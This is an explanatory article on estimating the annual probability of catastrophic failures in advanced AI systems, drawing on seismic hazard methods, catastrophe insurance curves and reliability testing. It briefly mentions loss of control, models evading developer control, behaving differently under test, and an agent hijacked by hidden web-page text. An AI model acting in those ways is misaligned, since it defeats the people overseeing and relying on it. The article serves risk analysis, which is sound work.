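# Estimating the annual probability of rare catastrophic failures in advanced AI systems

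## What an annual probability and an exceedance curve say

The annual probability of a disaster is the chance that at least one happens within a year. Engineers estimate it for dams, reactors and buildings near faults, and insurers use it to decide how much capital to hold against hurricanes. For advanced AI systems, meaning large trained models that write software, operate computers and act for long stretches with little supervision, it is the chance that within a year such a system causes, or gives someone the means to cause, harm above a stated level. Severe cases are few or have never happened, so nobody can calculate this probability directly from past events. Estimates have to rely on weaker evidence: failure-free use, near misses, tests, analysis of how a failure would unfold, and the judgement of people who know the systems.

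Nuclear engineers and seismologists met the same shortage decades ago, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The risk is then the whole table of scenarios, with each row listing one scenario, its likelihood and its damage.

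They rejected the common shortcut of multiplying probability by consequence. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing $1 trillion and a certain yearly loss of $1 million both give $1 million a year, but a company can budget for the certain loss and would not survive losing $1 trillion.

Critics of the *Reactor Safety Study*, a 1975 assessment of American nuclear plants, objected that a table of scenarios may leave out the one that matters. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a row called "other" and asking what probability it deserves, given that no unlisted scenario has occurred in all the years of operation so far. This turns a vague worry into a number that people can argue about. It does not make the number small, because a few years without an unforeseen accident are little evidence about accidents expected once in a thousand years.

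### Rates, probabilities and return periods

The annual rate, written λ, is the expected number of events per year. It can be larger than one (a region may have three damaging storms a year), whereas a probability cannot. To pass from one to the other, analysts usually assume that events arrive independently of each other and at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. The chance of at least one event in t years is then

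1 − e^(−λt).

When λt is small, the formula gives almost exactly λt. A rate of 0.01 a year means a 0.995% chance in one year, and people reasonably call both "1%". The approximation fails for larger values. At a rate of one a year, the chance of at least one event in a year is 63%.

Seismic hazard maps, which feed into building codes, show how these quantities fit together. A common kind of map gives the strength of shaking that the ground at each place has a 10% chance of exceeding in 50 years. Why 50? The USGS, the United States Geological Survey, explains in a fact sheet that this is a typical building's lifetime. To find the annual rate, set 1 − e^(−50λ) equal to 0.10 and solve:

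λ = −ln(0.9) / 50 = 0.0021 a year.

The return period is one divided by the rate, here about 475 years. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About Return Periods*, a page for users of such maps, uses the term "475-year return-period ground motions". A stricter map, for a 2% chance in 50 years, has a rate of 0.0004 and a return period of about 2,475 years.

Return periods are easy to misread. Baker (2008), in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA)*, warns that a 100-year return period is an average time between events, and that reporting the rate itself avoids some of the confusion. Under the Poisson assumption, ground shaking with a 475-year return period has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in any given 475 years, and its annual probability stays the same after it occurs. A return period can also be much longer than the life of the system it describes. If a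 piece of software stays in use for two years and has a failure with a 1,000-year return period, the chance of that failure during those two years is about 0.2%.

### Reading an exceedance curve

A single annual rate applies to one threshold of harm. An exceedance curve shows, for every level of harm, the expected annual rate, or the annual probability, of events at least that severe.

An invented company has two scenarios on its list. A service outage costs $10 million and happens at a rate of 0.1 a year, and a data breach costs $100 million and happens at a rate of 0.01 a year. Kaplan and Garrick sort the scenarios by damage and add up the likelihoods, starting with the most damaging. Only the breach causes a loss of more than $10 million, so the curve is at 0.01 for losses above $10 million and up to $100 million. Both scenarios count for losses of $10 million or less, so the curve there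 is at 0.11. The curve is a staircase that can only go down as the loss grows. With many scenarios, the steps become small enough to draw a smooth line through them.

Insurers use such curves every year and get them from catastrophe models. These models simulate many thousands of possible years of storms, earthquakes and fires, estimate the damage to a database of insured property, and add up what insurers would pay. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026), from a company that sells these models, gives the following points on the worldwide curve, with its figures from 2021 for comparison.

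| Chance that a year's insured losses reach the amount | Return period | 2021 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | $176 billion | $309 billion |
| 1% | 100 years | $285 billion | $477 billion |
| 0.4% | 250 years | $359 billion | $606 billion |
| Average year | – | $87 billion | $171 billion |

The 1% row means that insured losses from natural catastrophes have a one-in-a-hundred chance of totaling $477 billion or more in any one year. The figure covers the whole year, so either a single giant hurricane or a bad run of smaller disasters could produce it. A curve for single events has the same shape but gives the chance that at least one event in the year causes a loss of a given size or more. The two are easy to confuse when a writer refers only to "the 100-year loss".

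The steepness of the curve shows how quickly losses grow as events become rarer. Moving from a 1% to a 0.4% annual probability of exceedance raises the global loss by only 27%, but it raises Latin America's by almost half, from $67 billion to $100 billion. Part of the reason is that the global total pools regions whose worst years seldom coincide. For the same reason, the regional 1% losses, which sum to $694 billion, do not add up to the global 1% loss. The regional average losses do add up to the global average, apart from rounding.

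Verisk draws its points from a catalogue of 100,000 simulated years, in which about 1,000 years should reach the 1% loss. One quiet year means little against such a catalogue, as Verisk argues about 2025, when no hurricane made landfall in the continental United States. Simulating so many years removes the noise of a small sample, but it adds no real-world evidence and doesn't correct errors in the model. The curve can also move a lot between editions. The average annual loss has nearly doubled in five editions since 2021. Verisk puts the growth in the value of exposed property at about 7% a year, which compounds to roughly 40%, so much of the remaining increase must come from new models, wider coverage and revised science. The curve also leaves out some losses, since the models cover the catastrophes behind 94% of insured losses in the past ten years.

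### Why the area under the curve is the average loss

The average annual loss is the average amount an insurer would pay per year over a very long period. It equals the area under the exceedance-rate curve.

The breach has a rate of 0.01 and costs $100 million. It therefore adds 0.01 to the height of the curve at every loss from zero up to $100 million, a strip 0.01 high and 100 wide, with an area of 1. The outage adds a strip 0.1 high and 10 wide, again with an area of 1. Each strip's area is a rate multiplied by a loss, which is just what that scenario costs per year on average. Together they come to $2 million a year. In symbols, with λ(x) for the rate of events that cost more than x,

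average annual loss = ∫ λ(x) dx, taken from zero upwards.

Verisk's curve gives probabilities for yearly totals instead of rates for events. The argument still holds if each simulated year is treated as a strip of height 1/100,000. The argument does not hold for a curve of each year's largest event, because that curve omits the year's smaller events.

Half of the hypothetical company's average annual loss comes from an event it should expect once a century. In most decades, the company would record average losses of about $1 million a year, which is half the true average. The error would be worse with a heavier tail, where very large losses remain comparatively likely, because more of the area under the curve would lie beyond the available data.

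### Cornell's sum

An engineer with a long enough river record can count the years in which the water rose above a given level. This is not possible for earthquakes because, according to Baker, observing the whole exceedance curve for shaking at one site would take thousands of years.

Baker argues that designers can't identify a worst case to design for, because whatever earthquake and level of shaking they choose, somewhat larger ones are still plausible. Engineers used to call the chosen event the "Maximum Credible Earthquake" and now call it the "Maximum Considered Earthquake".

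Cornell (1968), in *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis*, offered a different route, which was to split the question into parts that people can answer. How often does each nearby source produce an earthquake large enough to matter? And when it does, what is the chance that the shaking at the site exceeds a given level? Multiply the two for each source, then add up the sources:

λ(x) = Σ νᵢ × P(X > x | event from source i),

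where νᵢ is the annual rate of events from source i, X is the shaking at the site, and the vertical bar means "given".

Take two sources. One produces earthquakes at a rate of 0.1 a year, and each has a 1% chance of shaking the site beyond the level of interest. The other produces them at only 0.01 a year, but each has a 20% chance. The sum is

0.1 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.003 a year,

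or a return period of about 333 years. Nobody need ever have felt such shaking at the site. Repeating the sum for other levels of shaking draws the rest of the curve.

For the multiplication, Cornell relies on the fact that if events follow a Poisson process with rate ν and each is independently severe with probability p, the severe events also form a Poisson process, with rate pν. The addition works because independent Poisson processes combine into a single Poisson process whose rate is the sum of their rates.

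The less active source supplies two thirds of the total here, though it is only a tenth as active as the other. Which source contributes most depends on the level of severity. Baker gives the example of a site with a magnitude 6.5 fault that ruptures at a rate of 0.01 a year and a more distant magnitude 7.5 fault that ruptures at 0.002 a year. For moderate shaking, about 0.38 times the acceleration of gravity (g), the more active fault contributes 0.005 of the total annual rate of 0.0065. At 1 g the two contributions are close, and beyond about 1.5 g the rarer, larger earthquake contributes more. So a long record of ordinary events may mostly describe a source that contributes little to the risk of extreme ones.

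Both inputs come from data that do exist. For the rates, seismologists count small earthquakes and extend the pattern upwards with the Gutenberg–Richter law,

log₁₀ λₘ = a − b·m,

in which λₘ is the rate of earthquakes above magnitude m, a reflects how active the region is, and b is typically close to 1. With b at 1, each further step in magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. Cornell's own example used a fit to 1,953 years of records from a region of Turkey, with b at 0.644. The fitted line implies about 195 earthquakes above magnitude 5 in that time and about five above 7.5.

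Engineers estimate the chance of strong shaking given an earthquake by pooling recordings from many sites and earthquakes. They need the spread of those recordings as much as the typical value, because a calculation that used only the typical value would miss most of the severe cases. Baker notes that in the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, instruments between one and three kilometres from the rupture recorded shaking from 0.15 to more than 1 times gravity, on a measure that engineers use for buildings.

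National hazard maps rest on descendants of this sum, though seismologists still argue about how well the maps have performed.

### Chance and ignorance

The scatter at Chi-Chi is an example of aleatory uncertainty, the chance variation that would remain even if we knew the true rates. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the rates or the model, and more knowledge could reduce it.

Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for what repeated trials would show and "probability" for a state of knowledge. For example, someone predicting the share of heads in 10,000 coin tosses can sensibly give a spread of possible shares, narrow for an ordinary coin and wide for a bent one. In risk analysis, the same approach produces a family of exceedance curves instead of a single curve. The 90th-percentile curve, for example, gives a frequency for each level of damage, and the analyst is 90% confident that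 the true frequency is no higher. Analysts commonly build such families with logic trees, which are sets of weighted alternative models.

Whether a failure rate is known or uncertain hardly affects the chance of a failure in a single year if the average rate is the same. Suppose an analyst thinks a failure rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.0001 a year. The average is about 0.005, so the chance of a failure next year is about 0.5%, the same as if the rate were known to be 0.005. Over a century, the chance of at least one failure is 40% with the known rate but 32% with the uncertain one, because a rate that is really low stays low in all hundred years. The practical consequences differ more than those figures do, because the analyst could use research to find out which of the two rates is right, but not to predict the year in which a known rate will produce a failure.

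The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model. Baker grants that knowing in more detail how a rupture unfolds might reduce the scatter in shaking, but sees little hope of that soon and recommends treating the scatter as inherent. An analyst with a more detailed model could attribute some of it to lack of knowledge instead.

### What "hazard" means, and what the seismic case takes for granted

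The word "hazard" is confusing because neighbouring fields use it differently. To Kaplan and Garrick, a hazard is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk, while crossing it on the liner Queen Elizabeth is a small one. Reliability engineers use "hazard rate" to mean the rate at which something that has survived until now fails, which may rise as a machine wears out. A seismologist's hazard curve is the exceedance curve that Cornell's sum produces for the strength of shaking, and it does not measure harm. To estimate deaths or financial losses, a catastrophe model also includes the chance that a given building fails under a given level of shaking.

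Earthquakes also suited Cornell's method. There are many small earthquakes for every large one, and the fairly regular Gutenberg–Richter law relates their frequencies, so small earthquakes help estimate how often large ones occur. Taken literally, the law allows earthquakes of any magnitude, but magnitude depends on the area that ruptures and a fault has a limited size, so practitioners cut the law off at a maximum magnitude. In 1968 Cornell said that there were too few large earthquakes to confirm this or any other assumption about the largest magnitudes, and that the choice of assumption could matter for long return periods.

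The sum also assumes that each source's average rate is constant and that its events are independent in time. Cornell knew that neither assumption is strictly true. Earthquakes have aftershocks, and the theory of how strain builds up in rock suggests that a fault that has just slipped is less likely to slip again soon. He judged the simple model adequate for the rare, major events that engineers care about. Baker cites later work that supports this, except where most of the hazard at a site comes from a single overdue source with a fairly regular cycle.

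A changing rate does not by itself defeat the method. Where ν varies with time, Cornell replaces νt by the integral of ν(τ) over the period, and the chance of at least one severe event becomes

1 − exp(−p ∫ ν(τ) dτ).

To use the formula, an analyst has to estimate ν(τ) in advance. Centuries of past activity on a geological fault are a fair guide to its next fifty years, but if a developer retrains or replaces an AI model within months, the analyst would have to forecast the rate for a system that does not exist yet.

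## Defining the failure, its severity and the exposure

Unlike seismologists, people who estimate the risk of AI failures have no agreed definition of an event or shared units for measuring it. They first have to specify what counts as a failure, how severe it must be, which systems they mean and what activity they are counting. Each of these choices can change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

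### Which events count

Analysts commonly distinguish accidents, where a system makes an error in ordinary use; misuse, where a person uses a system to cause harm; and loss of control, where a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. These categories can overlap in practice. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, separates accidents from misuse by the purpose for which the provider offers the system. Harm from errors or bias falls within that purpose, while use outside it is misuse, even if the system worked as designed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) mentions a case that is harder to classify, in which hidden text on a web page hijacks an AI agent. The attacker and weak filtering of the agent's inputs both contributed to the harm, and the user did nothing wrong. Someone who estimates accidents and misuse separately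 and adds the results could count this case twice or miss it.

Some definitions leave out whole categories of failure. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of a Californian law on advanced AI, limits "catastrophic risk" to three kinds of conduct by a model: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; and evading the control of its developer or user. A model whose dosing errors killed thousands of hospital patients would probably fall outside all three.

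*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares how existing definitions describe AI's role in causing harm. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, accepts events in which an AI system is "implicated". The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, requires that AI "directly or indirectly leads to" the harm, and the Californian law refers to a model that will "materially contribute" to it. None of these definitions requires AI to be the only cause.

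Suppose investigators examine 1,000 serious cyberattacks from one year. They find that the attackers used a language model at some point in 600 of them, that 30 of those would have failed without it, and that in one case an AI agent attacked without any human instruction. The annual number of AI cyberattacks is 600 if AI only has to contribute, 30 if it has to be a necessary cause, and 1 if it has to act alone. The necessary-cause test comes closest to what most people want to know, but it is the hardest to apply because nobody observes what would have happened without the model.

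An analyst also has to decide where one event stops and the next begins. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, both for a failure that recurs and for harm spread over many deployments of one model. The OECD allows a "series of events" to be a single incident. If a flaw in a medical model kills one patient in each of 60 hospitals, an analyst can record one event with 60 deaths or 60 events with one death each. With a threshold of 50 deaths, only the first record contains a catastrophe. The average yearly harm, which is the area under the exceedance curve, is the same either way, but the tail of the curve differs. An analyst can settle the matter by setting a rule before counting, for example that all harm from one flaw within 90 days is one event.

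### Measuring severity

The choice of severity threshold alone can change an estimate a hundredfold. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a 2022 tournament in which the same people estimated the risk at two severity levels. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record on shorter-range questions) gave a 0.01% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year span by 2030, and a 0.0001% chance that it would cause extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by then. For outcomes by 2100, the medians were 2.13% and 0.38%, less than a factor of six apart, so no fixed factor converts estimates for one threshold into estimates for the other.

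Lower thresholds are common too. A "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act can be a single death. The Californian law's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An earlier version of the bill set the number of people at 100, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* defines the event as a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths.

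*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) provides an ordered six-band scale on which these definitions can be placed.

| Band | Deaths, from | Damage, from | Definition whose threshold falls in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | EU serious incident (one death) |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | California (over 50 people or $1 billion) |
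| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | – |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $400 billion | Epidemic with over 100,000 deaths |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | – |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Over 10% of humanity dead |

The boundaries come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, starting at 21, and rounding. 21 becomes 20, 21 × 34 = 714 becomes 700, 714 × 55 = 39,270 becomes 40,000, and so on. Each band is wider than the one below it. The second spans a factor of 35 and the fifth a factor of about 140. Wide bands suit harms that nobody can estimate closely, but they also put an epidemic with 50,000 deaths in the same band as one with 3 million.

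The scale equates each death with $10 million of damage up to the fifth band. Wisakanto and colleagues print $40 billion for the fourth band, which breaks the pattern and is almost certainly a misprint for the $400 billion shown here. The rate drops below $1 million per death in the top band, presumably because the world has less than $5,000 trillion of property. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a rate similar to that of the lower bands, equating 12,000 expected deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each.

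The exchange rate between deaths and money matters less than what each unit leaves out. A count of deaths leaves out a cyberattack that ruins a bank and kills nobody. Monetary damage is usually given as a yearly total, which doesn't show whether it came from one incident or many. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) aim for statements of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages". A thousand thefts of $2 million each would push the annual total past $1 billion, but none would count under the Californian definition, which requires a single incident.

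A single table can mix definitions. Hadshar lists the tournament's catastrophe forecasts beside the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of about 14% by 2070. According to a footnote, Carlsmith's event involves damage on the order of $1 trillion or more, which belongs in the fourth band. The tournament's catastrophe is the death of 10% of humanity, which belongs in the sixth.

Test scores cannot serve as a severity scale because they are not measured in units of harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a model's capabilities are a source of risk, and that a score measuring them is an input to a risk estimate.

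### Which systems, with which safeguards, in which year

Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to record a "generational scope", which can be a single build of a model, a family of versions, or a whole product series including future versions. They also ask them to record which guardrails the assessment assumes.

The number of systems matters because rates add up. If 20 comparable models each have a 0.05% annual rate of causing a separate severe event, each developer can truthfully report an annual risk of 1 in 2,000 while the public faces a total rate of 1% a year. If a regulator applied a limit meant for the whole industry to each model, the limit would be 20 times too lenient.

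Safeguards can matter just as much, and some of them are outside the developer's control. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median expert put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The figure fell to 0.4% if AI companies also blocked attempts to get around their models' restrictions and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. If an estimate is labelled only "with safeguards", readers can't tell whether it assumes mandatory screening.

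An annual probability also needs to state the year it applies to. The superforecasters' 2.13% by 2100 averages about 0.03% a year, while their 0.01% by 2030 averages only about 0.001% a year. They evidently expected the risk to rise, so "the annual probability" without a date could mean either figure.

### Converting between units of exposure

Developers can measure failures per query or per run, whereas the public and insurers care about calendar years. The conversion is a multiplication. A model with a failure chance of 10⁻¹² per query that answers a billion queries a day has

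10⁻¹² × 10⁹ × 365 = 0.365 expected failures a year.

If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.365), or about 31%, even though the chance per query is only one in a trillion.

Murray and colleagues give a similar conversion for aviation. They cite the American rule that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, and convert this to one event in 114,155 aircraft-years. They divide a billion by the 8,760 hours in a year, which assumes that the aircraft flies continuously. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, the same limit is one event in about 333,000 years. For a fleet that keeps 10,000 aircraft in the air around the clock, it is one event in about 11 years.

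Multiplying the estimated rate by the forecast number of queries is valid only if the forecast queries arise under the same conditions as the queries used to estimate the rate, the system behaves the same way in both cases, and a single query can cause the harm.

The condition about circumstances fails easily because dangerous queries are rare and clustered. If only one query in a million gives the model an opportunity to do serious harm, and it fails in one in a million of those, the average over all queries is again 10⁻¹² and the expected number of failures is again 0.365 a year. If the developer then doubles its traffic by signing up accounting firms, the number of dangerous queries stays at 1,000 a day and the risk doesn't change. If the new traffic comes from criminals, failures could far more than double. A new version of the model, or a model that behaves differently under test, similarly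 breaks the condition about behaviour.

Other harms take more than one query. Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish accrual, where a small chance of a large harm builds up over time, from accumulation, where small harms add up to a large one. Multiplication works for accrual but is of little use for accumulation, or for a weapons project that takes thousands of queries over several months. For misuse, Murray and colleagues therefore estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. With 50 groups making two attempts a year and a success rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of successes is 0.01 a year, however many queries each attempt takes. AI may attract more attackers and also let each one attack more often, and this method counts the two effects separately. For model theft, the natural measure of exposure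 is how long the developer stores the model, since thieves can take a model that nobody is querying.

If runs are not independent and many copies tend to fail together, the expected number of failures is still 0.365, but the chance of at least one is lower than 31%, because the failures are concentrated in fewer episodes.

The unit of probability can change unnoticed even within one method. In their main text, Wisakanto and colleagues define likelihood as the chance that an outcome occurs within the assessment period, with one year and five years as examples. But in their table of likelihood levels, they explain "1 in 10" as a 10% chance per attempt. An event with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt is near the bottom of that table. With a million attempts a year, its annual probability is 63%, which falls in the top level.

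### Total risk and added risk

Some disasters could happen without AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about human-caused epidemics in general, and the median expert gave a baseline risk of 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. In that case, the total risk is 1.5% and the added risk is 1.2 percentage points. Because the event is defined without reference to AI, the experts only had to compare the risk in 2028 with and without that capability, and nobody has to decide whether AI caused a particular epidemic.

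The two measures can give different impressions of the same safeguard. The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% cuts the total risk by about two thirds, but it cuts the added risk by almost nine tenths, from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1.

Added risk also depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose five developers offer equally capable models and an attacker needs only one. Each developer can say that its own model adds almost no risk because the other four would still be available, although the five together account for the whole increase. The Californian law partly closes this gap. It excludes harm from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, but in AGORA's text the other source must be something "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't rely on this exclusion just because a rival's model provides the same information.

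Loss of control has no baseline of this kind, as Murray and colleagues note. An AI system cannot escape human control in a world without AI systems, so the baseline is zero and AI adds all of the risk. That makes the baseline easy to subtract but the risk harder to estimate, because there is no earlier record to adjust. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues can start with historical rates and case studies from before attackers had language models, then ask what AI changes.

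### A question that someone can score

A fully specified question might read: "What is the probability that, during 2028, at least one publicly available AI model from any developer carries out a cyberattack that no human instructed and that kills more than 50 people within a year? The probability is for the level of use that actually occurs and the safeguards in place at the time. A named panel will decide by the end of 2030 whether the deaths would have happened without the model, and will count all attacks from one initial intrusion as a single event."

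The question "How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe in the next few years?" is badly specified. Scoring a forecast means comparing its probability with a yes or no outcome, and this question doesn't specify a date or finding that would settle the outcome. One forecaster could answer 2% and another 60%, and five years later both could claim they had been right.

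## Estimating from no failures, few failures and near misses

Suppose four years have passed without an AI failure above the chosen threshold. Dividing zero events by four years gives a rate of zero, which can't be right if such a failure is possible. But the record rules out very high rates, and an analyst can calculate which ones.

### The rule of three

If failures follow a Poisson process with rate λ, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). The analyst looks for the rate at which such a quiet record would have only a 5% chance:

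e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n = 2.996 / n ≈ 3/n.

If no failures occur in n years, the 95% upper bound on the annual rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Four years without a catastrophe therefore lower the upper bound only to 0.75 a year, or one catastrophe every 16 months.

To support a rate below 10⁻⁴ a year, the analyst needs 3/10⁻⁴ = 30,000 failure-free system-years. Running 10,000 copies of a model for three years adds up to that total, but copies that share a flaw tend to fail together, so they provide less evidence than 10,000 independent systems would. A developer who counts queries instead would need 3 × 10¹² of them without a failure to show from use alone that a model fails less than once in 10¹² queries. At a billion queries a day, that takes more than eight years.

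### How much depends on the prior

The "95%" means that if the rate were above 0.75 failures a year, more than 95% of four-year periods would contain a failure. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75. To calculate that chance, the analyst has to assign probabilities to the possible rates before looking at the record (a prior distribution), then use Bayes' theorem to update them with the record.

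A convenient family of priors, the gamma distributions, has two parameters, a and b. After k failures in n years, the mean estimate of the rate is

(a + k) / (b + n).

The prior works like an earlier record of *a* failures in *b* years. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Statisticians like the Jeffreys prior, which has *a* = ½ and *b* = 0, because it gives the same answer whether they work with the rate or with the average time between failures.

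| Failures in four years | Failures divided by years | 95% upper bound | Mean with Jeffreys prior | Mean with flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.19 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.57 | 0.625 | 0.75 |

With zero failures, the flat prior gives twice the Jeffreys estimate, however long the record is. After 400 years without a failure, the posterior means are 0.0025 and 0.00125. The relative gap shrinks only as failures occur, and after ten failures the estimates differ by about 5%.

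An analyst who believes that such failures happen about once in 1,000 years might choose a = 1 and b = 1,000. After four years without a failure, her estimate falls from 1/1,000 to 1/1,004. The same record can therefore lead to an estimate of 0.25 a year or about 0.001 a year, and the difference comes entirely from what each analyst believed beforehand.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, turned the flat-prior result into a forecast. After a period t₀ without failure, the chance of surviving a further period t is

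t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If an engineer starts with no particular belief about a system's reliability and it then runs for four years without failing, it has an even chance of running for another four and a 20% chance of failing in the next year. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the engineer would first have to observe that many hours without a failure.

### What testing can show

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software to the standard that aircraft need. They assumed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which means an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies would wait an average of 114 years.

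Butler and Finelli found that engineers could test very slow systems faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to about 1.3 years. But flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time, and testers also have to determine whether each output was correct. Checking is also a problem for AI agents, because one run can last for hours and somebody has to work out whether the agent did anything wrong.

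Another idea is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. They extended a line fitted to this trend and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The common bugs show up early and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini report real test data with the same pattern. After 40 failures of a command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that nobody can set an upper limit in advance on how bad it might be.

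A developer might instead argue that its methods have always produced safe models. Littlewood and Strigini treat such a record as a series of trials with an unknown chance of success. If every value of that chance is considered equally likely at the start, then after n successes in n trials, the expected chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight safe models in a row would give the ninth a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of failure. This estimate is generous, because it treats the ninth model as the same kind of thing as the first eight.

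In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

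Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would show that self-driving cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Testing can establish the part of an exceedance curve where harm is mild and frequent, but it becomes useless towards the tail. It also gets harder as systems get safer, because there are fewer failures to count.

### Starting from partial knowledge

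Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, replied that engineers usually know something about a car's safety before testing starts. For example, a car may have a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop, and engineers can verify such a system in ways they can't verify a neural network. But knowledge like this isn't enough to justify a complete prior distribution, and with few or no failures the choice of prior determines the result.

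Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the engineer, who states only one belief, such as 90% confidence that the self-driving cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Many different priors fit that belief. The method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the safety claim after testing.

For a failure-free record, the worst prior puts the 90% exactly at the engineering goal ε and the other 10% just above p, the rate the engineer wants to rule out. If the cars drive n miles without a death, the odds that the claim is true grow by a factor of e^((p − ε)n).

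The engineer starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, so the record has to multiply the odds by 2.11. With p at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε at a hundredth of that, n is 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the engineer starts with only 10% confidence that the goal is met, the odds start at 1 to 9, the record has to multiply them by 171, and the distance rises to 476 million miles.

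The same arithmetic applies to an AI system. An analyst who is 90% sure that a system's failure rate is no more than 10⁻⁶ a year, and wants 95% confidence that it is below 10⁻⁴, needs about 7,500 failure-free system-years instead of 30,000. An analyst who is already 95% sure needs none. The method therefore reduces testing only as far as the analyst can justify the initial belief. Zhao and colleagues also point out that, under this method, no amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the 10⁻⁶ goal.

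Software updates also complicate these estimates. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results support a reliability claim only for the version tested. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a constant failure rate may still be a fair first approximation if an unchanging backup system provides most of the safety. They add that an updated neural network will make different mistakes for the backup system to catch.

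Records also need enough detail to distinguish types of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that either lets a car proceed or intervenes. In their example, it makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions. Two are unnecessary interventions and two are failures to intervene, which are far more dangerous. They find that if the log records only the total of four failures, even a cautious analyst can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

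### Catastrophes that nobody survives to record

All of these calculations are valid only if someone would have recorded any failure that occurred. In the extreme case, a catastrophe would kill everyone who could have recorded it, so anyone alive to check the record will find no such catastrophe, whether the danger was large or small.

The size of the effect depends on how often an event leaves no observers. Suppose events occur at a rate λ and each has a chance q of killing everyone. Survivors can only have seen the other events, which occur at a rate λ(1 − q). The rule of three then gives

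λ < 3 / (n(1 − q)).

If q is 0.9, four years without a recorded failure give an upper bound of 7.5 failures a year, ten times the earlier bound. As q approaches 1, the bound grows without limit.

Philosophers disagree about whether to make this correction. The formula treats the existence of survivors as given. Someone who treats it as evidence can argue that survivors are more likely to exist if the danger is small, and so keep the ordinary bound.

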